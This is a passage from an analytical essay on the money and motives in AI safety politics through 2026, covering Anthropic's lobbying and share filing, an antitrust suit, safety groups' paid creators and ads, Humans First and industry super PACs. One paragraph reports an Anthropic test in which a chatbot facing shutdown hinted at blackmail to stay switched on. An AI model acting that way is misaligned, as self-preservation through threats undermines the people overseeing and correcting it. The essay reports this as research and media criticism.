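The first was SB 1047, in 2024. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and the state could have sued them if a model caused mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. Altman had asked for licences a year earlier, but OpenAI opposed this bill in a letter signed by Kwon. Google and Meta opposed it too. Musk supported it, although it would have covered his own company. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. This is evidence against Ng's theory, because most of the largest companies fought the kind of law that he thought they were using fear to obtain.

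Anthropic's position is harder to interpret. Lansing (2026) writes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that the company "publicly opposed" SB 1047, but this leaves out how its position changed. In July 2024 Anthropic asked for a weaker bill that would punish companies after a disaster rather than police them beforehand. Legislators made many of the changes, and Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company might have acted this way because it was worried about bad law or about its own liability.

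Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, two weeks before Sacks's post. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train very large models. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill. The revenue threshold seriously weakens Sacks's charge, because a start-up with $5 million in revenue is exempt from those duties and doesn't need to pay for a compliance team to meet them. Sacks could reply that other states might set lower thresholds, or that fifty different state laws would burden everyone.

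But the endorsement isn't strong evidence that Anthropic made a sacrifice, either. Anthropic had been publishing this sort of plan since 2023, so the law mostly required other large labs to do what it was already doing. Economists call this strategy "raising rivals' costs". Kwon says OpenAI "did not oppose SB53" and only commented on how it fitted with other standards, whereas Field writes that the company publicly fought it. Both descriptions have some basis, because OpenAI had asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead, which would have spared it much of the law. Anthropic again disagreed with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal to make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

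In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act, which two House members had introduced in July. Both bills would require outside evaluators to assess AI companies for catastrophic risk, but Anthropic's draft would let the evaluators certify themselves. It would also require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before blocking a dangerous model. The court would weigh the harm a block might do to the developer, but the draft doesn't instruct it to weigh the harm of releasing the model. The draft would also override state laws on advanced AI, including SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier.

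Calvin, whom OpenAI had suspected of serving a rival, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a longer passage in which Cimino explained that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted to see in law. Hashim also praised parts of the draft, such as the provisions on company security.

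The draft fits Sacks's accusation poorly, since a company that wanted to crush its rivals with regulation would be unlikely to ask for rules this light. It fits another kind of capture much better, in which a company seeks a mild national law that overrides stricter state laws. I think this is the best evidence that Anthropic's commercial interests shape its policy, and it suggests they lead the company to favour too little regulation rather than too much.

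### What the company spends and what it tells investors

A company gives up little by issuing a warning, so the warning is weak evidence that the company is sincere. Suppose a sincere company would warn the public nine times out of ten, and a cynical one six times out of ten, because warnings also attract staff and investors. Hearing the warning should then raise the odds of sincerity by only half. A large sacrifice can be much stronger evidence. If one in five sincere companies would give up a large contract over its principles, but only one in fifty cynical ones would, seeing a company do it should multiply the odds of sincerity by ten.

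In February 2026 Anthropic announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports political candidates who favour AI safeguards. By this test the gift isn't very informative, because Andreessen's bootleggers would also fund politicians who want regulation. The company's dispute with the Pentagon is more informative. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but that an appeals panel upheld the label in September. A company that only wanted favours from regulators would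 probably have avoided this dispute. The dispute is better evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for some of its principles than that it fears extinction, which the two sides weren't arguing about.

Anthropic repeated its warnings in its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, telling investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing (28%), compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing of more than 250. Anthropic also told investors that the rules it supports could "slow our growth relative to competitors", the opposite of what Sacks had alleged.

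Statements like these prove rather little, even though they look like confessions. Investors can sue a company for leaving out an important risk but hardly ever sue one for listing too many, so lawyers include everything. Lansing argues that Amodei could not have denied the dangers when one of his own employees warned of them in September, because a draft of the filing already existed. That may be true, but it can't explain warnings Amodei gave years earlier.

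The founders' letter in the same filing is the best support for the advertising theory. They wrote, "To build AI is to harness cognition itself", and added that anything so powerful could also do harm. They presented Anthropic as a company founded largely to secure AI's benefits and avoid its dangers, so the danger is part of the sales pitch. It didn't deter investors, since the share sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. But the size of the sale doesn't show that the warnings attracted investors, who may have cared mainly about revenue.

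### The lawsuit over slowing down

In September 2026 four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the main evidence is that Amodei published an essay on 12 September urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded in agreement the same day. The plaintiffs say that such a deal makes a paid subscription less valuable because the product improves more slowly. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they also trace the alleged coordination to *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself,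 or to companies asking the government for regulation.

This version of the profit motive makes more economic sense than Sacks's. Each lab spends enormous sums to keep up with the others. If they all slowed down together, each could save money and keep its place. A safety pact and a cartel would therefore look alike at first. To tell them apart, one would have to see whether the companies agreed on specific safety tests, whether outsiders could check compliance, and whether development could speed up again once the models passed. Four companies would also struggle to keep such a deal profitable for long if other developers did not slow down.

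The plaintiffs will probably struggle most to prove that there was a deal. Under American antitrust law, merely behaving alike is not collusion, and agreeing with an essay is different from promising to do what it recommends. Altman's reply gives the plaintiffs some support, since he said OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption "to begin the work". But any coordination happened in public, and Amodei had publicly asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to cover safety talks, which the organiser of a secret cartel would be unlikely to do.

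The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, accuses the companies of acting in their own interest but still takes their warning seriously. He said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies controlled its safety.

### "Not a safe AI company"

Many safety advocates now make much the same accusations against Anthropic as its enemies do. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first", "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public", and has "lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center pointed out that Anthropic had in February dropped its unilateral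 commitments to pause development, and that it presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage.

More than 1,000 people had signed the statement within a week. They included Steven Pinker, who calls most doom scenarios preposterous; Émile Torres, who helped to coin TESCREAL; the physicist Max Tegmark of FLI; leaders of the campaign group PauseAI; and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything", said Dan Hendrycks, the center's director. The range of signatories makes the statement harder to dismiss as one faction's quarrel, but it also means that readers can infer little from a signature about why someone distrusts Anthropic. Pinker and Tegmark, for example, presumably had quite different reasons.

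The statement is hard to reconcile with the belief that safety donors direct the groups they fund. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Moskovitz's grantmaker was the Center for AI Safety's main funder in 2023 and also funds Resolution, whose co-founder Geoffrey Irving signed the statement. If these donors gave orders to protect their investments, the groups did not follow them. That leaves only the subtler influence of choosing whom to fund.

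The statement was coordinated. The center wrote to people, collected their names and chose the eve of the share sale to get attention. It did this openly, putting its own name and contact address on the campaign.

### Believing a warning and profiting from it

Andreessen's theory depends on "Baptists", who sincerely believe in a danger, and "bootleggers", who profit from warnings about it, being separate people, but one person can be both. A locksmith may warn a town about burglars because the burglars are real, and sell more locks as a result. The locksmith's profit gives the town a reason to check the crime figures, but it doesn't justify leaving doors unlocked.

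Anthropic similarly describes its position as "a calculated bet" in a document on how its models should behave, which Lansing quotes. The bet is that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have companies that care about safety among the leaders. On this view, the company has to make money to build the expensive models it needs to influence the field. This makes the belief compatible with profit but hard for outsiders to test, because almost any commercial decision, from raising $81 billion to dropping a promise to pause, can count as necessary for staying in the lead.

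Financial interests can bias people's views about AI risk without anyone lying. Employees who think AI is dangerous choose to work at a company that agrees with them, and many receive shares in it. Someone who resigns to give a warning, as Jacob Coxon did in September 2026, normally loses any shares that have not yet vested. Those who stay have a financial reason, which they may not notice, to think that the danger is real but that their employer is the right one to handle it. Similarly, OpenAI's executives could honestly believe that a law is badly written and also be glad to avoid it.

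Self-interest is more likely to distort the remedies a company proposes than the warnings it gives. Anthropic's leaders had little to gain when they first said they feared AI, and many people with no stake in the company share that fear. But the provision in Anthropic's draft bill about harm to the developer would directly benefit Anthropic. A senator could reasonably treat the company's account of the danger as one informed opinion among many, and give very little weight to its opinion of its own bill.

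Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned about existential risk for years, told *Transformer* in October 2026 that people who put safety first should leave the leading AI companies.

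## Adverts, paid video makers and campaign groups on the safety side

In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) advertised for a social media manager at $120,000 to $160,000 a year. The job included planning a calendar of posts, joining comment threads and finding video makers to spread the center's material. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese commentary critical of publicity on both sides of the AI debate, quotes the advert's phrase for this, "build the amplifier network". Safety groups clearly organise their messaging, and much of the evidence is in their own public documents. It is less clear whether people who see the messages can tell who is behind them.

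### Who pays the video makers

Safety groups pay video makers because their own channels reach few people. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, gives the example of ControlAI, a British nonprofit. Together, the videos on its own YouTube channel had drawn just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with another channel drew 1.6 million, and an episode of Hank Green's *SciShow* that it sponsored drew 1.8 million.

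FLI pays video makers through its *Digital Media Accelerator*, which it advertises on its website. The scheme had funded 30 projects by the time of the Post's report, and its application form mentioned plans to spend $100,000 a month. Effective Altruism New Zealand's notice for applicants, also titled *Digital Media Accelerator*, suggests topics such as misaligned goals, control problems and the concentration of power in big technology companies. All three are dangers, so FLI is choosing the subject much as it did with its grant for reporting on AI harms.

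The Frame Fellowship trains and pays video makers. According to one applicant's appeal on Manifund, Manifund runs it with Mox and Explainable, and ControlAI is a partner. *The Frame Fellowship*, a notice for the first course, offered flights, housing, meals and a stipend for eight weeks in San Francisco. In return, 60% of what the fellows published during those weeks had to be about AI's effects on society, such as workplace automation or the risk of catastrophe. According to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, the fellows made more than 260 pieces, which drew an estimated seven million views. A second, ten-week course began in September 2026.

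The 60% rule sets the subject without requiring a particular conclusion. Janet Oganah, one of the first fellows, posts about AI mainly in relation to jobs. Green took ControlAI's money and still told the Post that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". But three in five of the first fellows later got funding or contracts from FLI, ControlAI and similar groups. A fellow who hoped for such a contract had a reason, even if nobody ever mentioned it, to avoid concluding that the danger was exaggerated.

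The Post's report gives no fee for any video. The best guide to prices is a proposal on Manifund by Akshyae Singh, who leads the Frame Fellowship. He asked for up to $55,000 to pay 100 creators for about 275 videos, or at most $200 a video. Build American AI, an industry-backed group, offered creators $5,000 for a video with the opposite message. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* estimates that each dollar spent on safety videos buys about 120 minutes of viewers' time, and calls this "attention arbitrage". Advertisers talk the same way, so the organisers have little reason to object when critics call the work advertising.

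Sometimes the content of a video is a bigger problem than the payment. Drew Spartz, whose channel *Species* provided mentoring for the Frame Fellowship, told an audience in Berkeley about his video on a test by Anthropic, where a chatbot that faced shutdown had hinted at blackmail as a way to stay switched on. The video flopped at first. Because of a detail he had found in Anthropic's paper, Spartz changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", and the video reached 10 million views. Huxiu points out that Anthropic's researchers had deliberately closed off nearly every legitimate way out for the models, and had never seen such behaviour in real use. Viewers who watched the whole video may have learned this, but many people see only the title. If it leaves them thinking a chatbot has tried to kill someone, it is misleading in the way that Ross's definition of propaganda requires.

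### When a sponsor has to be named

American law has several narrow rules requiring people to disclose that they were paid to express an opinion, but no general one. YouTube also has its own disclosure rule.

| Rule | When it requires disclosure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides | A business pays someone to recommend its product or service | Opinions about policy, which sell nothing. The agency also has little power over nonprofits |
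| Federal Communications Commission's sponsorship rule | Someone pays a television or radio station to carry a message | Streaming services and social media |
| Federal Election Commission's disclaimer rules | An advert urges a vote for or against a federal candidate, or names one on air shortly before an election | Issue adverts that name no candidate, and influencers' paid posts on their own accounts |
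| YouTube's paid-promotion rule | A sponsor pays for all or part of a video | Videos whose makers don't declare the payment |

A YouTuber could therefore take a nonprofit's money, warn that AI may kill everyone and never mention the sponsor, and probably break only YouTube's rule. So pointing out that a video was legal is a weak answer to the charge of concealment. Critics who say a sponsorship was undisclosed also need evidence, and they have to check both the video and its description to get it.

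The safety groups are fairly open with anyone who looks them up. ControlAI discussed its paid videos with the Post, and the Frame organisers introduced their second group of fellows in a public post, *Meet the Fellows*. But someone who comes across a fellow's clip on TikTok has no reason to look. A fellowship is harder to label than a sponsored episode because the stipend supports a person for eight weeks rather than paying for a particular video. Mentioning the fellowship in the fellow's profile would solve most of the problem.

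### "Protect What's Human"

FLI's biggest advertising campaign began on 9 February 2026. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, announced on FLI's behalf that "Protect What's Human" could spend "up to $8 million", starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. News reports gave the figure as $8 million, omitting "up to". North Carolina's share was $1.2 million for television, streaming and online adverts, according to Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what's human* (2026).

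The two adverts, "Wisdom" and "Hands", show children on bicycles, farmers in wheat fields and carpenters cutting wood. One says that machines cannot raise children. The other says that "our hands built America". Combs (2026) reports in *'Protect what's human'* that this second advert ends with the words "Protect what's human, regulate AI."

Nothing in these lines mentions extinction. FLI's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, was much blunter with Cardinal & Pine, speaking of risks to "the human race as a whole" and saying there was "a year or two" to get a handle on them. A few months earlier, FLI had organised a petition to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A viewer who agreed that children need human teachers might be surprised by how much further FLI wanted to go. I think critics are entitled to complain about the emphasis, but FLI has been open about its view of superintelligence,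 and campaigners of every kind lead with arguments that most people already accept.

The adverts are ordinary open campaigning. FLI announced them under its own name, with a press contact, and lists the campaign among its projects. The sponsorship rule required television stations to identify who had paid. It did not cover the streaming and online versions, and the election rules probably didn't apply either, because the adverts seem to have promoted a policy rather than a candidate.

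FLI was less open about the campaign's paid creators. Huxiu describes a recruitment page by People First, an influencer agency, which sought construction workers, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans, with or without a large following, to post for "Protect What's Human". The page repeatedly mentioned hard work, family, faith and freedom. Creators would submit a draft, revise it, publish it and be paid 10 to 15 working days later. Huxiu treats this process as a sign of how far the manufacture of opinion has gone, but much of it is standard for the agency. People First's *Join Us to Raise Awareness*, a page for a different campaign, lists the same steps and payment period.

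In its sales pitch, *Our Approach*, the agency People First tells clients that people trust other people, "not traditional ads from governments or corporations", and offers more than 20,000 creators who can speak "authentically". Clients are therefore paying partly for a message that doesn't feel like an advert. A clear advertising label would make it feel like one, so the agency and its clients have some reason to keep labels small.

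Whether this was astroturfing depends on those labels. If a veteran's post said that FLI had paid for it, it was an advert. If the veteran presented it as spontaneous, it was astroturfing, even if the veteran believed every word. In its launch statement, FLI promised to "spotlight" the stories of everyday Americans but did not mention paying any of them. It isn't clear how many people took up People First's offer, what they earned or what they had to disclose, so the accusation is plausible but unproven. FLI could settle it by publishing the instructions that creators received.

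Conservative critics could also point to a 2022 press release in which the agency, People First, named Democratic campaign committees, a public employees' union and Black Lives Matter among its clients. Those clients are an odd match for a recruitment page about faith and freedom, but agencies work for many clients, so the list is weak evidence of FLI's own politics.

Megan Garcia, the campaign's best-known supporter, differs from an anonymous recruit because her views clearly came before FLI's adverts. Her 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. She sued the companies responsible for the chatbot, and had also testified to Congress before she joined the campaign. Huxiu accepts that her grief is real but objects that an $8 million lobbying effort gives one family's tragedy extra political weight. Most campaigns that feature a victim do this. Her case is evidence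 about chatbots and teenagers, not about superintelligence.

### The offer to Sabine Hossenfelder

On 5 September 2026 Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist who makes popular science videos, said that someone had offered her money to tell viewers that AI will kill us. According to Huxiu's account of her video, the offer came from a lobbying firm that would not say who was paying. The firm had already written the script and chosen which papers she would cite, which warnings she would repeat and how frightened she should look, which left her little room to change anything. She turned the offer down. Hossenfelder also said that others pay for optimism about AI, and that most such deals stay hidden.

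If her account is accurate, this offer fits the charge of paid propaganda much better than anything in the Frame Fellowship. The fellowship paid people to cover a subject and let them write their own material, while this firm wanted to pay her to express a particular conclusion with a particular facial expression. The secrecy also went further than usual, because she would not have known who the sponsor was and so could have told viewers only that someone had paid her.

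The buyer is unnamed, however, so nobody can trace the offer to a known group. It might have come from a safety organisation, a donor acting alone or a company that wanted attention for some other reason. The story therefore doesn't prove anything about what FLI or ControlAI does. Huxiu concludes that much of the anxiety in people's feeds is paid for, but a single offer that its recipient refused is weak support for such a broad claim.

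Hossenfelder had little obvious reason to invent the story, apart from the views that a video about it would attract. The firm's emails, or reports of the same offer from other creators, would make her account much stronger. A firm that had written a script would presumably have approached more than one person, and anyone who accepted would have recited nearly the same words. Researchers could search video transcripts for matching passages, a version of the test that Schoch and colleagues used on Twitter.

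### Humans First

The most detailed accusation that a group is a false front concerns Humans First, which campaigns against the power of big AI companies. In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel called the group a "censorship vehicle" that effective altruists had disguised as a popular movement. He argued that they needed conservative faces to sell AI regulation while Trump was in power, and that the founders had not publicised their jobs at CAIS. In March 2026 David Sacks shared Schachtel's essay on X and called the group "a censorship power play". His post drew more than 21 million views, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, and Elon Musk called the essay "troubling".

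Schachtel was right about the group's origins. The fullest account is *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, published by *Transformer*, which discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has also given CAIS more than $10 million. Joe Allen, who covered AI for Steve Bannon's *War Room* podcast, says he began discussing the group with CAIS's two leaders, Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, in the summer of 2025. Zhang and a CAIS colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the group in California in January 2026, and CAIS lent it money. CAIS staff also asked others in AI safety who could lead the group's conservative wing, and a former Tea Party organiser suggested Amy Kremer, who had helped to organise the rally before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, led the left wing.

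A safety organisation did plan this, and it aimed to reach conservatives. But Humans First then called itself nonpartisan and recruited progressives just as openly. When Spitfire News attended a meeting in a New York church, all three speakers had a background in left-wing organising and the audience seemed to lean liberal. A group built only to fool the right would probably not have held that event.

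When the reporter from Spitfire News asked who funded the group, an organiser said that CAIS had incubated it. Another organiser told NBC about the loan. Both disclosures are evidence against a determined effort to hide the connection. But Schachtel found no mention of the founders on the group's website, and someone who heard about the group on *War Room* might not have thought to ask. None of the rules in the table would require Humans First to name CAIS. I would call this a modest failure of disclosure, which one sentence on the website could have prevented.

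In response, CAIS wrote that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better", which is surprising because most of its money had come from the largest funder associated with EA. Allen replied, "I have not been head-hunted and stooged", and he had been warning about transhumanism on Bannon's programme for years. He doesn't share the fear of extinction, and told *Transformer* that he found the doomers' warnings exaggerated but compelling enough to build a movement on. Critics could fairly use that remark, since it suggests that a co-founder valued some of the warnings more for their effect than for their accuracy.

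Schachtel himself weakens the claim that conservatives were repeating what others had told them to say. He writes that the scepticism of Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck could well be genuine, and that the organisers "didn't build these views. They harvested them." Both men had signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which came out of a conference in New Orleans in January 2026. Schachtel treats the declaration as part of the same hidden operation, but FLI lists it among its own projects, and Ekō says on its petition page, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), that the people behind the declaration asked Ekō for help.

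In April, a month after the New York meeting, Humans First became a purely conservative group with Kremer in charge. She said in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that left and right "operate in completely different ways". In *Transformer*'s view, attacks from the right also played a large part in the change. Allen left because he wanted the group to stay nonpartisan. The Daily Wire's *Fake MAGA Anti-AI Group's Conservative Branding Crumbles* accused Humans First of retreating from an "America First" position to a nonpartisan one, but the group had moved from nonpartisan to conservative.

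Kremer says she first heard of effective altruism only a few months before she spoke to *Transformer*. She told the Washington Examiner that the group had "not taken any money from" Moskovitz. That may be literally true, but the group started with a loan from an organisation he had funded heavily, and it had not repaid the loan by the summer. Kremer would not say how large the loan was, and the group did not answer a question about other donors. Both questions are reasonable, given that the movement's leader insists it is "not for sale".

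The money does not seem to have protected the donors' investments. In New York, Humans First asked politicians to refuse donations from 11 AI companies, including Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested. There is also little evidence for the "censorship" part of the accusation. The main bill the group supported in Florida was meant to stop children from opening accounts with chatbot companions without a parent's permission. Opponents worried that it would force adults to prove their age online, which is a serious privacy objection but very different from a plan to control what AI may say.

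In a Humans First letter in May, more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, asked the president to vet powerful AI models before release. In Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), the group's spokesman, Chris Barron, says its members have been loyal to the president "from the very beginning". Sources familiar with the administration told Axios that nobody in the group had any influence in the White House.

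The group's ordinary supporters seem to be real. A Republican consultant claimed, apparently wrongly, that protesters in its photographs were AI-generated. That summer *Transformer*'s reporter found more than 30 people protesting against a data centre in Kenilworth, New Jersey, as part of a national day of protest called by Humans First. Few of them knew much about the group beyond its name, and their politics varied widely. Renee Spaziani, who had helped to organise the protest, learned about Kremer's part in the January 6 rally from a journalist on the day of the protest, and said, "My focus is on opposing the data center."

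## Undisclosed campaigns by the AI industry's political groups

Supporters of the AI industry have set up several political groups since 2025, and one can ask whether the five claims apply to them too. Jordan Schachtel, who accused Humans First of disguising its backers, is senior policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group that opposes AI regulation and does not name its donors. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* mentions his job in an investigation of influencers who probably took undisclosed money to promote articles, including some he wrote.

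The largest of these groups is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must name its donors). Its affiliate, Build American AI, is a dark-money group (a nonprofit that may spend on advocacy without naming its donors). Axios reported in *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) that the affiliate would run adverts for the industry's legislative agenda in Congress and the states.

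### Election money on both sides

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Fortune (2025) reported that the group would oppose politicians it saw as holding back the AI industry. It wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. In April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but *The Influence Machine* describes that figure as a total of contributions and commitments.

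The network supports politicians in both parties. One of its two leaders, Zac Moffatt, is chief executive of the Republican consultancy Targeted Victory, and the other, Josh Vlasto, used to be press secretary to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer. In May the network endorsed three Democrats who had said AI needs regulation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Two former members of Congress, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, founded a rival network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic itself gave money to a linked nonprofit on the condition that none of it be spent on elections, though the gift could free up other money for campaigns.

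The next table compares the two sides. The figures for the primaries, the elections in which parties choose their candidates, come from Stan and from Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?*

| | For lighter rules | For stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| All primaries, to mid-June 2026 | Leading the Future: more than $22 million | Public First: more than $13 million |
| The Bores primary in New York, final count | Leading the Future: more than $8.1 million against him | Public First: about $15 million for him |
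| Advocacy outside elections | Build American AI: total unknown | Anthropic's gift to Public First's nonprofit: $20 million. FLI's adverts: up to $8 million |

Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's main AI safety law. In his race, which attracted more AI money than any other, the side that wants stricter rules spent nearly twice as much as the industry's side. He lost anyway, to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. (Sledge's analysis of election filings gives $21.3 million for the race, slightly less than the two amounts in the table add up to.)

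Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The network had just over $20 million left at the end of the campaign, so it may have spent as much as $120 million in fifteen months. Yet according to a tracker that Stan cites, all the AI super PACs together, including Public First's, spent $79 million on congressional races. At least $40 million therefore seems to have gone elsewhere, unless some donors never paid what they had promised. The obvious possibilities are state elections, staff and Build American AI, which publishes the least. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's findings, says the network also sent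 more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules, presumably because the filings show the payment to each corporation but not whom it paid. Leading the Future did not respond to a request for comment.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt's original total implies $50 million a year for the whole safety side, and Leading the Future may have spent at nearly twice that rate on politics alone. Its $120 million would be about ten times the $11.9 million in Open Philanthropy grants that clearly involved public media or advocacy. But the $11.9 million was a minimum, and it leaves out Public First and FLI. The safety side also has plenty of political money, as the Bores race showed.

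### Innovation Council Action's missing $100 million

Innovation Council Action announced in March 2026 that it would spend more than $100 million on the midterm elections (Macias, 2026, *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push*). Taylor Budowich, a former deputy chief of staff in Trump's White House, runs the group, and David Sacks endorsed it. The White House had reportedly been unhappy that AI donors were funding Leading the Future, which also helps Democrats.

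There is almost no public record of the money being spent. In June, Transformer searched federal records and found no election spending by the group or gifts to other committees. A committee that had listed the same website as the group had filed to close at the end of April. The group replied that reports about its spending and structure were still accurate and had never depended on that committee. Its YouTube video promoting American AI companies had 15 views. In November, Hashim (2026) wrote in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm* that the $100 million had "never materialized". Critics of the industry who include that sum in its political spending therefore repeat the mistake of counting Buterin's gift to FLI at its full market price.

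The group's donors remain unknown. According to a filing in Utah, two of its three directors are senior executives of Craft Ventures, Sacks's venture capital firm. The third, Chris Applegate, appears to be a consultant who manages Vice President Vance's relations with donors. Craft said that it was not a donor or involved in the group, and that its employees may sit on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. A board seat is a closer tie than most of the ties Wang found among safety groups, because directors are responsible for what an organisation does, but it doesn't show who funds the group. Since Sacks had complained about "propaganda money", he could reasonably be asked what he knows about the funding of a group he endorsed.

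Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* found that the group had created web pages, later taken down, that called worries about job losses, data centres' energy use and AI safety "hoaxes".

### Paid videos about Chinese AI

In May 2026 Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers and politics, reported in WIRED that Build American AI was paying for a social media campaign. According to her article, *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers*, lifestyle influencers first promoted American AI and innovation. Marketing agencies then began to offer sums such as $5,000 for a TikTok video that presented China's progress in AI as a threat. A staff member at one agency, SM4, said the goal was to shift public debate by making Chinese AI look like a serious risk to Americans' safety and well-being. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns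 against big technology companies, said in its statement *ICYMI* (2026) that the campaign also courted "left-of-center" influencers.

The evidence about who was behind this is unusually direct. According to the newsletter Obsolete, Lorenz was one of the people the campaign tried to recruit, so she could describe the offer first-hand, and the agency's employee explained what the client wanted. Sabine Hossenfelder describes a similar offer, but the client in her case is unknown.

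By the standard set out for safety groups, the claims about money, coordination and concealment hold for this campaign. Viewers would have seen a lifestyle creator giving a personal opinion, with no sign of who had paid for it. Insincerity is harder to judge, because plenty of Americans worry about China without being paid to. The campaign is also awkward for people who complain about paid fear of AI, because Build American AI was paying to spread fear of China, a popular argument against slowing American companies down.

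Leading the Future brought up "dark money doomer groups" in its reply to WIRED, which does not explain why its own affiliate's videos carried no label. OpenAI said it had no corporate affiliation with either organisation and had "not provided funding or any other support to them". It is not clear how many influencers accepted the offer about China, or whether the videos changed anyone's mind.

Model Republic, which belongs to Tyler Johnston's Midas Project, later found a larger set of promotions on X. In at least two dozen campaigns, more than 80 influencers had posted links to articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. The links passed through a tracking address that seems to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays for each click or sign-up. Most of the posts did not mention payment. One was labelled as an advert and named Build American AI, but this links the group only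 to that post.

The campaigns are too inconsistent to have had a single client. Some supported selling Nvidia's chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with warning Americans about Chinese AI. Others attacked OpenAI as "woke". Three of the promoted articles favoured caution about AI. Urban Legend declined to comment.

Build American AI has also claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* calculated from Google and Meta data that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on adverts to collect sign-ups, or a little over a dollar a name. Campaigns of every kind advertise for supporters, and the people who signed are presumably real, so this isn't astroturfing in the strict sense. But "grassroots" suggests that people organised themselves, and clicking on an advert takes much less commitment than attending a protest in Kenilworth.

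### "John Doomer"

In June 2026 Lorenz and Johnston reported that two anonymous accounts on X both had links to Build American AI. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked AI safety advocates, and the other, "John Doomer", posed as one.

The John Doomer account answered one warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the phrase "we don't call 911". Obsolete describes other posts that compared Altman to a caterpillar that wears the remains of its victims and said an AI apocalypse was less than twelve months away. The account also boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage their data centres' cooling.

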